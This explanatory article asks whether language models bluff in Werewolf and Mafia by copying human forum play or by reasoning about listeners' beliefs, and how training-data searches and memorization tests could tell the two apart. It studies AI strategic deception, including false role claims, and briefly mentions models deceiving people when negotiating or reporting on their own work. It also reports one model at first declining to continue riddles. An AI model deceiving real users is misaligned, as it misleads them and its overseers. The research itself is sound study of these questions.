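# Do language models bluff in Werewolf and Mafia by imitating human players or by reasoning about beliefs?

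## Werewolf, Mafia and the written record of human play

Werewolf and Mafia are two names for one party game. A few players hide among a larger group. They know each other's identities, while the others know only their own. Each night the hidden players kill someone, and each day everyone argues and votes on whom to throw out. Hobbyists call this kind of game "social deduction" because the players have little evidence except what the others say. The rules permit lying, and the hidden side can hardly win without it. Researchers have therefore used the game to study deception, first in people and more recently in large language models.

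Language models lie fluently in Werewolf, but they may be copying the lies of human players, who have played the game in writing on public websites for about 25 years.

### A seven-player game

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, built a text-only version of Werewolf for language models. It has seven players: two Werewolves and a village made up of a Seer, a Doctor and three ordinary Villagers. The Werewolves know each other, so they also know that everyone else belongs to the village.

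Each round starts at night, when the Werewolves choose someone to kill. The Seer chooses one player and learns whether that player is a Werewolf. The Doctor chooses one player to protect without knowing the Werewolves' target, and if that player is the target, nobody dies. In the morning everyone hears who died, the survivors speak in turn, and then they vote the player with the most votes out of the game. The village wins once both Werewolves are gone, and the Werewolves win as soon as they equal the remaining villagers in number.

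Suppose Ana is the Seer, Boris is the Doctor, Farah and Goran are the Werewolves, and Chloe, Dev and Emil are the Villagers. On the first night the Werewolves kill Emil, and Ana checks Goran. In the morning Ana says, "I'm the Seer. I looked at Goran last night and he's a Werewolf." Goran replies, "She can't be, because I'm the Seer. I looked at Dev, and Dev is fine. Why is Ana in such a hurry to get rid of me?"

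Goran has made a false role claim, which is a public statement that he holds a role he does not hold. Because Ana had already claimed the same role, players would also call it a counterclaim. Boris, Chloe and Dev know that the game has only one Seer, so at least one of the two is lying, but they cannot tell which. Goran also said truthfully that Dev is a Villager, which he knows because he is a Werewolf. This is safe to say, and it gives Dev a reason to side with him. *Putting the Con in Context* (Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero, 2022) distinguishes falsehoods, lies and deception. A falsehood is an untrue statement, a lie is a statement the speaker does not believe, and deception is getting someone else to hold a false belief, which can be done with a true statement.

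The outcome of the vote depends heavily on those beliefs. Six players are alive. Goran and Farah will vote against Ana, and Ana will vote against Goran. The Werewolves need only two of the three undecided players, while Ana needs all three, because two would only give her a tie. If Ana is voted out, five players remain, two of them Werewolves. The Werewolves then win by killing one more player that night, which leaves two against two, unless the Doctor protects their target. According to MafiaScum Wiki, a players' encyclopedia, a guilty player can do little against a result from a real Cop (the Mafia name for the Seer) except gain a day by calling the Cop a fake. In a game of seven, one extra day is often enough for the Werewolves to win.

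The Seer's word matters so much because the villagers otherwise have almost no information about who the Werewolves are. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008), in *Mafia*, proved that in an idealized game with no detective, the citizens can do no better than vote at random. The two sides then have comparable chances when the number of mafiosi is around the square root of the number of players. With even one detective, the mafia must be a fixed fraction of the group to stay competitive. If the group grows a hundredfold, the mafia therefore needs to grow only about tenfold without a detective, but about a hundredfold with one. The proof for the detective game assumes that citizens can vote anonymously and exchange secret messages, which ordinary players cannot do, but the result still explains why a Werewolf would want to pose as the Seer or discredit the real one.

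### From Moscow to the forums

Dmitry Davidoff, a psychology student at Moscow State University, created Mafia in 1986, according to a history of the genre by Boing Boing (2014), though Davidoff himself dates the first game to the spring of 1987. His version had no Seer or Doctor. Players taught it to one another at colleges and conventions and added roles over time. In 1997 Andrew Plotkin, a writer of interactive fiction, brought the werewolf version to his local game group. A publisher who played in the group was selling printed cards a few years later.

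Games played around a table leave no transcript, so the written record begins with online play. In August 2000 a player known as mith ran a game on a puzzle website, the Grey Labyrinth, and in March 2002 he opened mafiascum.net, a forum only for Mafia. The site's own MafiaScum Wiki describes the loss of faces and voices as an improvement, because players have to base their suspicions on logic and voting patterns. The forum also records everything players used to persuade each other.

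Forum play is slow. A single game day on Mafiascum usually lasts two weeks, and players must post at least every 48 hours. Faster formats followed in chat rooms, browser games and phone apps. The site werewolv.es offers the same rules at two speeds, with either twelve-hour days and nights or rounds that take minutes (*How Werewolf works*). By 2018 real-time games had become more popular than forum games.

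### What people wrote down

The largest public collection of English-language play comes from the Mafiascum forum. De Ruiter and Kachergis (2018), in *The Mafiascum Dataset*, copied more than 700 games from the forum's archive and cleaned them, which left 9,676 documents from 685 games. Each document holds everything one player wrote in one game. The documents average 3,940 words and total about 38 million. *UNIDECOR* (Velutharambath and Klinger, 2023), a survey of deception datasets, counts 2,237 of them as deceptive and 7,439 as truthful. These labels describe the player's role, so everything a mafioso wrote in a game counts as deceptive, including any true sentences.

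The lies leave only a faint trace in the wording. De Ruiter and Kachergis trained a simple classifier to distinguish documents written by mafiosi from those written by townspeople. Given one long document of each kind, it ranked the mafioso's as more suspicious 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they included documents as short as 50 words, the figure fell to 59%.

The original threads are more useful than the dataset for learning how to lie, because the dataset separates each player's posts from the replies. A thread contains the claim, the other players' reactions, the vote and the moderator's announcement of the eliminated player's true role, so a reader can see which lies worked. False claims suit some games better than others. De Ruiter and Kachergis note that in some online formats the mafia's best play is for one member to claim a leading role; the town then knows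 that one of two players is lying. In most of the Mafiascum games they collected, players do not know which roles are in the game, so a second claim proves less.

The other collection is small and much more controlled. Ibraheem and colleagues recruited 460 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to play Mafia by text chat, paying them $2.50 each plus extra for waiting. They analyzed 44 games, with 421 players and 2,162 messages. The only roles were mafioso and ordinary bystander, so nobody could claim to be a Seer. The mafiosi told plainer lies. They said it was too early to judge anyone, cast suspicion on players they knew to be innocent, or invented a motive for another player. One criticized a player for being too casual about life and death. So few messages would have little effect on a language model's training, but they show how people lie when they have just learned the rules and have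 no forum tradition to draw on.

Some of the advice in strategy guides amounts to a script, a stock move tied to a surface situation. An older version of Board Game Arena's *Tips werewolves* recommends that anyone accused of being a werewolf try to pass as the Hunter, a villager who can shoot someone. It also includes a "fortune teller theory" that the player to the right of a Seer killed on the first night is usually a werewolf, which nobody could derive from the rules. The current page has more careful advice on timing: with two werewolves in play, the Seer should come forward once six or fewer players are alive.

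Other guides teach reasoning that arithmetic supports. Kirschstein, in *The Ultimate Werewolf Online Strategy Guide*, advises a village without special roles to vote someone out when an odd number of players is left and usually to skip the vote when the number is even. In the seven-player game without the Seer's and Doctor's powers, a village that votes at random every day must vote out one of two Werewolves among six players and then the last one among four, which gives it a 1/3 × 1/4, or about 8%, chance of winning. If it skips the vote at six, as Kirschstein advises, the next killing leaves five players. The village must then vote out one of two Werewolves among those five and, after another killing, the last one among three, which raises its chance to 2/5 × 1/3, or about 13%.

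Guides to lying in these games also discuss what listeners will think. In *The Art of Fake Claiming*, written for players on the gaming forum Smogon, UncleSam reviews roles that a mafioso might pretend to hold. A claim to be a "Rogue" is nearly impossible to disprove, but it now looks suspicious because so many mafiosi have made it. Claiming a bullet-proof vest is a better choice until everyone starts doing it. UncleSam suggests copying the grammatical mistakes in genuine role messages, because the player can then ask why a faker would have included them. werewolv.es' *Understanding Your Mafia Group's Meta Game* tells werewolves to work out whom a real Seer would have checked before they invent a result, and tells villagers who face two Seer claims to ask whose checks make more sense. The written record of human play therefore includes both ready-made lines and explicit lessons in reasoning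 about beliefs, and a model trained on it could have learned either.

Players use distinctive jargon. "Town" and "scum" are the two sides, and to "fakeclaim" is to make a false role claim. SC2 Mafia Wiki's *Forum Mafia Terminology* lists "breadcrumb", a veiled hint at one's role, left early to point back to later, and "bussing", which means turning on a teammate to look innocent. "WIFOM", short for "Wine In Front Of Me", is an argument that depends on guessing what the other side will guess.

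### How the record can reach a language model

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, they gather an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the public web, and train the model to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the actual next token more probable. To predict well in a Mafiascum thread where three players have just turned on a fourth, the model needs some grasp of what cornered players write. They often claim a role, and nothing in the training procedure marks a false claim as a lie.

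The second stage turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers. They then have it produce its own answers, score them using human ratings, another model's ratings or automatic checks, and adjust the model towards answers that score well. This training teaches a model to follow an instruction such as "You are a Werewolf; here is the game so far; speak." Many recent models also learn at this stage to write out their reasoning before they answer. Habits from pretraining can survive this training. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, play 100 separate games of rock-paper-scissors. In every game it correctly reasoned that the best strategy is to choose at random with equal odds, yet it clearly favoured rock overall. Xu and colleagues attributed the bias to the pretraining data, which is plausible, but their experiment doesn't show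 where the bias came from.

Game threads and guides are the sort of text used in pretraining because they are plain, plentiful and mostly open to anyone. The Mafiascum corpus can also be downloaded. But NYMGamer, a researcher's blog, describes a forum where people had to sign up to read years of past games, so a web crawler without an account would have missed them. Outsiders usually have to infer whether a particular model's training text included such writing about the game, since developers seldom publish a full list of what they used.

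Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) argue in *LieCraft* that models may have memorized strategies for well-known hidden-role games from the many guides online, or may be mimicking the tropes of the genre. Either possibility makes any experiment with these games harder to interpret, and they built a new hidden-role game partly to avoid this problem. They also point out that a game suspends the ordinary rules against lying, so even a clever lie in one may reveal little about how a model behaves elsewhere.

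When a model playing Goran claims to be the Seer, it may be imitating accused players in its training text who said the same thing in similar situations. Or the claim may be strategic deception, where the model chooses it for what Boris, Chloe and Dev will believe on hearing it and how they will then vote. Both explanations can fit the same words, but they give different expectations for how the model will behave outside the game. A model that has only learned a script for accused players should have little to say once the village and the accusation are gone, although it may have learned other scripts for other settings. A lie chosen for its effect requires a listener, something to gain, and a fair idea of what the listener already believes, and a model can have all of these when it negotiates a price or reports on its own work.

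## Stating the explanations so that they predict different play

"Imitation" can mean repeating a sentence from an old forum thread, or applying a principle from a strategy guide to a position nobody has written about. An experiment that detects repeated sentences may not detect this use of a principle. It is more useful to distinguish four explanations of a lie, which differ in how much the choice depends on the present game and on the people listening. Suppose again that Ana, the Seer, has accused Goran, a Werewolf, and that a language model playing Goran answers by claiming to be the Seer.

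### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is verbatim recall, in which the model reproduces a passage of its training text, perhaps with the names changed. If Goran's speech matched a Mafiascum post almost word for word, recall would be the natural explanation. Recall is a weaker explanation for a whole game, because each speech has to answer what the other players have just said, and after a day or two of discussion no memorized game is likely to fit.

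A model that follows a script can use new words, but a surface feature of the situation triggers its move, as when Goran claims to be the Seer because somebody accused him. The best evidence for scripts is how alike many speeches sound. *Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) criticizes games played among language models for their "templated utterances". *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) prints a game among seven copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. On the first morning, a Werewolf and a Villager gave nearly the same three-sentence speech about sharing observations and not jumping to conclusions. This similarity is ambiguous evidence, because the Villager spoke later and may have copied the Werewolf, and a Werewolf has good reason to sound like a Villager.

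In the general-strategy explanation, the model has learned a principle, such as "discredit whoever holds damaging evidence", and applies it according to who is alive, who has claimed what, and how many votes each side needs. Guides teach such principles, which would explain sensible play in positions that no guide describes. Applying them does not require thinking about a particular listener. Kirschstein's advice to skip the vote when the number of players is even, for example, works just as well for a player who never considers what the others believe.

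With belief modeling, the model estimates what each listener believes, predicts how each possible statement would change those beliefs and the resulting votes, and chooses accordingly. Goran could have chosen the claim to have checked Dev this way, aiming it at Dev more than at Boris or Chloe. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) measures how an accusation in Werewolf changes listeners' beliefs about both the accuser and the accused, and a speaker who models beliefs would need to predict both changes. The strongest evidence for this explanation would be a lie that changes when only the listeners' knowledge changes.

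Only belief modeling fully counts as strategic deception. General strategy is a borderline case. People worked out its principles for their effect on listeners, but a player can follow them without estimating that effect.

### Imitation and belief-based play as formulas

Let h be the history, meaning everything the speaker has seen so far, including their own role. Let m be a statement they could make. An imitator samples from the human distribution:

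choose m with probability P(m | h), the share of people who said m after a history like h.

If people in Goran's position claimed to be the Seer 20% of the time, a perfect imitator does so 20% of the time. "Behavior cloning" means training a program to reproduce recorded moves, and *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes it as the standard way to model human behavior from data. Recall, scripts and general strategy can all approximate a perfect imitator, but they differ in how much of the history they use.

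A belief-based player does something else:

choose the m with the highest value of Σ P(b | h) × U(m, b), summed over b.

Here b is a set of beliefs the listeners may hold, P(b | h) is the speaker's estimate of the probability that they hold it, and U(m, b) is the payoff the speaker expects from saying m to listeners with those beliefs.

*Learning to Discuss Strategically* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a small game in which the outcome depends heavily on what players believe. It is a version of One Night Ultimate Werewolf with two Werewolves and a Robber, who may secretly swap roles with one of the Werewolves at night. The three players then talk and vote, and each wins (+1) or loses (−1) according to the role they hold at the end. Suppose the Werewolves end the discussion thinking there is a 1/4 chance that the Robber did not swap, and consider the two possible swaps equally likely.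 In the equilibrium the paper derives, both Werewolves then vote against the Robber, who loses. If they put the chance at 1/3, the Robber's expected payoff is 0.25, and at 1/2 it is 1, a certain win. These payoffs are the same whatever the Robber did at night. The Robber should therefore try to leave the Werewolves with a particular degree of doubt about the swap, which is a more exact aim than sounding innocent.

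Jin and colleagues also built a player in which a separately trained program picks a tactic, such as honest evidence or deceptive accusation, and a language model puts it into words. This worked better than asking the language model to pick the tactic itself, which suggests that a model can be better at wording a lie than at choosing one.

Players can also fall between the two formulas. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, put imitation and payoff-seeking on one scale by having a program maximize

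expected payoff − λ × distance from human play,

where the distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. With a large λ the program imitates people, and with a small one it pursues the payoff. They applied this to Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, in a version without conversation. In chess they combined a copy of human play with a search through possible continuations, which has roughly the same effect. The copy alone predicted 53.2% of the moves of players rated just above 1900, who are strong amateurs. With search it predicted 54.3% and also played better. The gain in prediction is small, but it makes sense if people look ahead too and a plain copy misses some of that.

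A model that wins more Werewolf games than the people in its training text could still be imitating them, so winning is poor evidence against imitation. Jacob and colleagues note that models trained to imitate the weakest chess players seem to outplay them, because individual players' odd mistakes average out.

### Why ordinary games cannot separate the explanations

Mafiascum players were reasoning about one another when they wrote, so a model that imitates their play well also reproduces the results of that reasoning. If players tended to falsely claim to be the Seer when the real Seer had few defenders, an imitator will do the same without working out why it helps.

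A model that imitates human players may also have to learn something about beliefs. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes writing as a process in which an author with beliefs and desires forms an intention to communicate, then produces text. A language model is trained only on the text, but it can predict the next words better if it infers the author's state of mind. Andreas tested this in a toy setting with three kinds of author. The first believed one set of statements, the second believed a different set, and the third believed both, including the contradictions. A small network learned to predict 10,000 short documents that weren't labeled by author. Halfway through a document, the network's internal state revealed the kind of author 98% of the time. When Andreas set that state to the average for one kind of author, the network wrote that author's statements 89%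 of the time.

Real models are much messier, but they show something similar. In another of Andreas's examples, Syd has eaten Lou's lunch and wants to keep Lou from noticing. GPT-3 finished the story by having Syd refill the lunchbox from a vending machine. The model learned to write this from text alone, yet the trick depends on what Lou would see and conclude.

The same ambiguity appears in the games. In one match run by Xu, Wang and colleagues, the Seer had learned overnight that Player 1 was a Werewolf. The model playing the Seer told the others that Player 1 had been talking a lot and might therefore be a Werewolf. This invented reason let the Seer warn the others without revealing its role. A player who models beliefs might do this, but it also resembles the forum players' "breadcrumb", so the model could have picked it up from them.

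More games of the same kind do not show whether models bluff by imitation or by reasoning. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, analyzed 5,404 public speeches from 150 Chinese Werewolf games among 12 models. Ordinary Werewolves used more words of both certainty and uncertainty than ordinary Villagers. Five language models, each judging one speech at a time, told the two roles apart 61% to 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But Werewolves also know who their teammates are and have a different goal, so the differences need not come from lying. Cui and colleagues had no human games for comparison and concede that the patterns may belong to strategic play in general. In a game with two sides, a player who only reads surface signs of guilt can also choose the same move as a player who reasons about minds, a problem that Mittal (2026), in *Triadic Werewolf*, calls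 cue sufficiency.

### Role-play and learned bluffing

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, object to describing models as deceivers. They argue that a dialogue agent has no literal beliefs or intentions, so it cannot deliberately deceive anyone. It plays characters, drawing on the novels, screenplays and interviews in its training text, and some of those characters are deceptive. Like an improvising actor, it has not settled on one part. In twenty questions, for example, a model may "reveal" a different object each time the user regenerates its last answer, with every object consistent with the earlier answers. This account suits Werewolf unusually well because the rules assign deceptive roles.

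The role-play account leaves all four explanations open, because an actor can recite lines or respond to the other people on stage. Shanahan and colleagues describe a dishonest car dealer with two buyers, one who knows a car's mileage but not its age and one who knows its age but not its mileage. To play the dealer well, a model has to mislead the first buyer about the age and the second about the mileage. A model that does this reliably is keeping track of what each listener knows, even if it is also playing a role. Shanahan and colleagues propose recognizing such deception by regenerating the model's answers. Made-up facts vary widely from one answer to the next, while a deceptive character may give consistent answers to one listener and different ones to a listener who knows something else.

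Their account mainly concerns models straight out of pretraining. They say it is unclear how far it holds after further training, and the assistants that now play Werewolf have had a lot of further training. They also point out that a role-played lie can cost its victim real money, so the account is no reason to worry less about the consequences.

People who learn to bluff from others can still use bluffs strategically. A newcomer may copy a false claim from UncleSam's guide and, a few games later, understand why it works and when it will fail. *Strategic Deception in Adults with Autism Spectrum Disorder* describes two ways for people to arrive at the same trick in a treasure-hunting game. A player can take the opponent's point of view and reason that moving away from the treasure will make the opponent think it lies in that direction and follow. Or the player can notice over many rounds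 that opponents tend to follow, and exploit the habit.

Research on children is mixed on how much a liar needs to understand other people's minds. *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) tested 97 children three times, about four months apart, starting when they were nearly four. Understanding that people want different things and that someone may not know a fact predicted how the children's lying developed, but understanding false beliefs did not. Other work, reviewed in *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors*, found that understanding false beliefs did predict lying, and that understanding beliefs about beliefs predicted keeping a lie consistent. So even in people, a successful lie is weak evidence that the liar worked out what the listener believed.

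### A Seer claim in numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows where the explanations differ. Suppose the Seer is alive and has a 0.6 probability of claiming the role, while each of two Werewolves has a 0.2 probability of falsely claiming it. All three decide independently, and nobody else claims. Chloe, a Villager, hears exactly one claim.

The claim is true if the Seer speaks up and both Werewolves keep quiet, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.384. It is false if the Seer keeps quiet and exactly one Werewolf claims, which has a probability of 0.4 × 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. Chloe should therefore believe the claim with probability 0.384/(0.384 + 0.128) = 0.75.

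If each Werewolf claims half the time, the two figures become 0.15 and 0.20, and Chloe's confidence should fall to about 0.43. If everyone knows that the Seer is dead, because the moderator reveals the roles of dead players, her confidence should be zero.

Now suppose Goran speaks last, under suspicion, and nobody has claimed so far. Let the chance that he survives the vote after a claim equal the Villagers' confidence in it, and let silence give him a 50% chance. The explanations then predict the following:

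- **Verbatim recall:** Goran says whatever the closest stored passage contains. The credibility of Seer claims in this group has no effect unless it changes which passage is closest.
- **Script:** Goran claims in all three cases, because he is under suspicion in all three. A more careful script would include the condition that the Seer is alive.
- **General strategy:** Goran claims less when many Werewolves are claiming, since guides warn that an overused claim loses credit, and he stops once the Seer is dead. Nothing tells him exactly when to switch.
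- **Belief modeling:** Goran claims when Chloe's confidence would be 0.75 and stays silent when it would be 0.43 or zero. He switches when Werewolves claim three times in seven, because her confidence is then exactly one half.

A belief-based player would be hard to recognize near that switching point, because claiming and staying silent are equally good there and the player may do either. Villagers cannot solve this with a fixed rule for whom to trust. Wang (2024) argues in *Optimal Strategy in Werewolf Game* that they must never treat any set of conditions as certain proof that a player is the Seer, because the Werewolves would then claim to be the Seer under the same conditions.

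A single claim rate does little to distinguish the two explanations. On the scale of Jacob and colleagues, the best compromise multiplies each move's human probability by e^(payoff/λ), then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose people claim 20% of the time in both cases where the Seer is alive, and the payoff is the chance of survival. With λ = 1, which keeps the player close to imitation, Goran claims 24% of the time when the claim is credible and 19% when it is not. With λ = 0.1, the rates are 75% and 11%. A model that claims 75% of the time in one setting might be trying to survive, or copying people who claim that often. A drop to 11% when the claim is not credible is harder to explain by copying, unless the people it learned from made the same adjustment.

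The case of the dead Seer is a weak test. People stop claiming to be the Seer once everyone knows the Seer is dead, so a model that imitates them well would stop too. Not making the claim is therefore evidence only against recall and the crudest scripts. A model that does make the claim has made a bad move, but it may just have lost track of the game. Xu, Wang and colleagues describe a model that, playing as a Villager, announced it had "verified" another player, which Villagers cannot do.

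### What each explanation predicts

More informative tests use situations where people's usual move differs from the best move, or where the written record offers no guidance. One such test disguises the game by changing the names, setting and wording while keeping the rules and payoffs. The predictions below assume that a model only imitates or only reasons about beliefs. A model may do both, for instance by choosing a lie for its effect on Chloe and then wording it with stock phrases.

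| Kind of test | Verbatim recall | Script | General strategy | Belief modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check what the model has read about the game | The lie matches a particular passage | The move is common in the text, in varied wording | The text teaches the principle, perhaps through another game | No particular text about the game is necessary |
| Disguise the game | The lie disappears | The lie disappears if the disguise removes the trigger | The lie survives if the model sees that the principle applies | The lie survives if the model understands the rules |
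| Change the payoffs so that the usual move loses | The model keeps making it | The model keeps making it | The model drops it if a learned principle covers the new payoffs | The model drops it |
| Change only what a listener knows | No change | No change | The lie changes where a learned principle mentions that knowledge | The lie changes to suit the listener |
| Examine stated reasons and internal activity | A stored passage drives the choice | The surface trigger drives the choice | The state of the game drives the choice | Estimates of listeners' beliefs drive the choice |
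| Compare with human lies | Same words | Same moves in the same situations | Similar moves, including in new situations | Different moves where human habits do not pay |
| Train without human games | The lie does not appear | The human script does not appear | The lie appears if other text or practice teaches the principle | The lie can appear if the model learns how listeners respond |

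## Finding out what a model has read about the game

A model can imitate human play only if its training text included that play or something close to it. An experimenter therefore starts by checking whether the text included game transcripts, forum threads, guides or other writing about the game. If the developer has published the text, the experimenter can search it. Otherwise they have to question the model and infer from its answers what the text included.

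Researchers can directly search the pretraining text of only a few models. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) knew of only two model families, OLMo and Pythia, whose whole pretraining text was public and indexed for searching. Most of the models in Werewolf experiments come from developers who keep their training text private, even when anyone can download the model.

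### Searching a training corpus

The quickest check is to look for a Mafia forum's website in the training data. In 2023 the Washington Post published a tool that looks up any web domain in C4, a filtered collection of web pages that developers often use for training. The blogger Willison (2023) found that his own site ranked 106,649th by amount of text, with 189,767 tokens. A search for mafiascum.net would show how much of the forum is in C4, but not which threads. The forum would be a tiny share of any large corpus. The 38 million words of the Mafiascum dataset are roughly 50 million tokens. If they were all in the 4.6 trillion tokens used to train one OLMo 2 model, they would make up about 0.001% of the total.

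The next step is to search for exact phrases. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that covers 5 trillion tokens. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in a text, sorted by the words that start there. For example, the text "I am the Seer and I am safe" has eight positions, which in alphabetical order begin "am safe", "am the", "and I", "I am safe", "I am the", "safe", "Seer and" and "the Seer". Because the list is sorted, the two entries that start with "I am" are next to each other. The program can therefore count a phrase by finding the first and last entries that begin with it, without reading the whole text. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

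Infini-gram needs a phrase to look for. OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built on top of it, starts from whatever the model has just written:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the most unusual ones, favoring long stretches with rare words. The number it keeps is 5% of the answer's length in tokens, so a 100-token speech would yield five.
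3. It fetches up to ten training documents for each stretch.
4. It merges stretches that overlap and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the whole exchange.

In one demonstration, an OLMo model wrote a Tolkien-style story containing the line "I'm going on an adventure", and OLMoTrace found the same words in a piece of Hobbit fan fiction. The tool could also look for matches to what a model says when playing a Werewolf, but nobody appears to have published a search of an open corpus for Mafia or Werewolf text.

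Such a study would be fairly easy to run. An OLMo model would play a few hundred games, and the experimenter would search its training data for forum jargon, distinctive sentences from guides such as UncleSam's, and the model's own speeches. The speeches should include both true and false Seer claims. If the true claims match forum threads as often as the false ones do, the experimenter would learn how the model talks about the game but little about why it lies.

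### When the words have changed

Exact search works poorly when someone changes a few words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first, because the new names split each passage into short pieces that appear in many documents. Player names would cause the same problem in Werewolf. An exact search for "I checked Dev last night and he's clear" cannot find the same sentence about a player with another name, so an experimenter should search for the words between the names.

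*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser search that can help. It covers 1.4 trillion tokens in about 0.3 seconds and allows for replaced, added or missing words. The program gives each word a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and compares the lists. "Gold medal" and "bronze medals", for example, have a similarity of about 0.62. To keep the number of possible variants manageable, the program builds them one word at a time and drops any opening that never occurs in the corpus. This method found test questions in training data that exact search had missed. It might match "I'm the Seer" with "I'm the Cop", but it would probably miss the same trick described in quite different sentences.

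A model can still learn from such descriptions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found many reworded copies of test questions in the training data of Olmo 3, even though its developers had tried hard to remove them. In controlled experiments, training on reworded questions raised scores on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, by up to 22 percentage points, while scores on a comparison test stayed flat. A model could likewise learn a script from dozens of paraphrased accounts and then use it in a speech that matches none of them. So if a search finds no match for a speech, the model probably didn't recall it verbatim, but it may still have followed a script.

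For each token a model writes, Li and colleagues take the model's 20 most likely candidates and check whether its preferences among them follow how often each one appears after the same words in the training data. When OLMo 2 miscounted the fruit in a list and wrote that one was "appearing 5" times, the correlation was 0.81, which suggests that a common phrase led it to the wrong number. Li and colleagues studied arithmetic, counting and capitalization, but the same measure could show whether a Werewolf's choice of "Seer" after "I'm the" follows the training data regardless of who is alive. Even a high correlation wouldn't settle whether the model was imitating or reasoning, since people may often claim to be the Seer because it works.

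### Asking a closed model to finish a text

When the training data is private, an experimenter can test whether a model has memorized a known text by giving it the beginning and asking for the rest. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, used this method and then checked whether the memories affected the models' answers. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and altered each one to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse's name is Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no explanation.

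Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, got 84.9% of the original riddles right but 50.7% of the altered ones. A group of 100 human participants got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones right. Most of the models' mistakes on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there.

In the memory test, each model received the first 40% of the words of an original riddle and was told to continue it word for word. Fascendini and colleagues chose 40% after a pilot showed that the first 20% was often too little to identify the riddle, while what remained after 60% was mostly a stock question such as "How is that possible?", which a model could guess. They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 with ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common, and counted 0.8 or more as nearly verbatim. Claude Opus 4.6 and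 Gemini 3.1 Pro each reached that level on 13 of the 30 riddles, and Qwen3.5 on only one.

For each standard deviation of better recall of a riddle, a model's odds of solving the original rose by 43% and its odds of solving the altered version fell by 24%. This would be expected if the models were retrieving stored answers. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had memorized as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, solved 86% of the altered ones, while Claude solved 35%. Evidently, a model can remember a text very well without relying on it where it doesn't apply. None of the models used extended reasoning in these tests, so the results may understate what they can do with it.

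The same design would suit Werewolf, though nobody seems to have tried it. The experimenter would give each model the first 40% of passages from forum threads and guides, then score its continuations. The next step would be to compare the model's recall of a tactic with its play in two positions, one where the tactic works and one where it loses.

Failing to complete a forum post would be weaker evidence that a model never read it than the same failure on a riddle. All nine models could finish one widely copied riddle and six could finish another, but a post that exists on only one page may leave no retrievable trace even if the model read it. Completing a post doesn't prove that the model read it, either. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that a model can finish a text word for word even when the text isn't in its training data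 under the usual definitions, which look for shared runs of tokens. Newly written posts in the forum's style would be a useful control, because a model could complete them only by guessing. Refusals need to be treated separately from failures. GPT-5.4 at first declined to continue four of the riddles, and Fascendini and colleagues asked again until it complied.

### Jargon, quizzes and remembered rules

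A model's slang may also show that it has read about the game. The experimenter gives it rules without slang and watches for words such as "WIFOM" or "fakeclaim". "Seer" doesn't count if it is in the rules, and "town" is too ordinary to prove anything. Only the first use of a word in a game should count, because other players may copy it after that. *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf* (2024) drew a list of special terms from nearly 1.4 million characters of strategy articles and books about the game to improve the transcription of recorded speech. A similar list could be used to count jargon in Chinese games.

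A quiz can reveal knowledge that never comes up in play. An experimenter could ask what "bussing" means, or why a player might leave a "breadcrumb", and include a few invented terms to check whether the model makes up definitions.

*FlashAdventure* (2025) used this kind of quiz for a set of 34 old browser adventure games. The researchers wrote ten questions about five of the games, such as what a player should do on reaching Main Street in a Sherlock Holmes mystery (get a newspaper from the boy selling them). Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no knowledge of the games. GPT-4o gave partly correct answers to three questions, mixed with invented details. For instance, it mentioned the boy and the newspaper but suggested buying the paper in a shop.

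In one case GPT-4o knew something about a game but did not act on it, which *FlashAdventure* calls a "knowing-doing gap". The case appears to involve the question about a tent in *Camping Room Escape*, which players can enter to find a sheet of paper. GPT-4o also did worse than Claude overall, completing 4.6% of the games' milestones compared with 6.6% when both used the same supporting software. Three half-right answers are weak evidence, and a model might guess that a tent has something in it. Still, a model that can explain a Werewolf tactic in a quiz may not use it in a game.

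Du and Zhang (2024) observed in *Helmsman of the Masses?* that models of the time relied on rules they remembered from other versions of Werewolf, which led them to play in ways that did not suit the version in front of them or even broke its rules. The paper does not report how often this happened.

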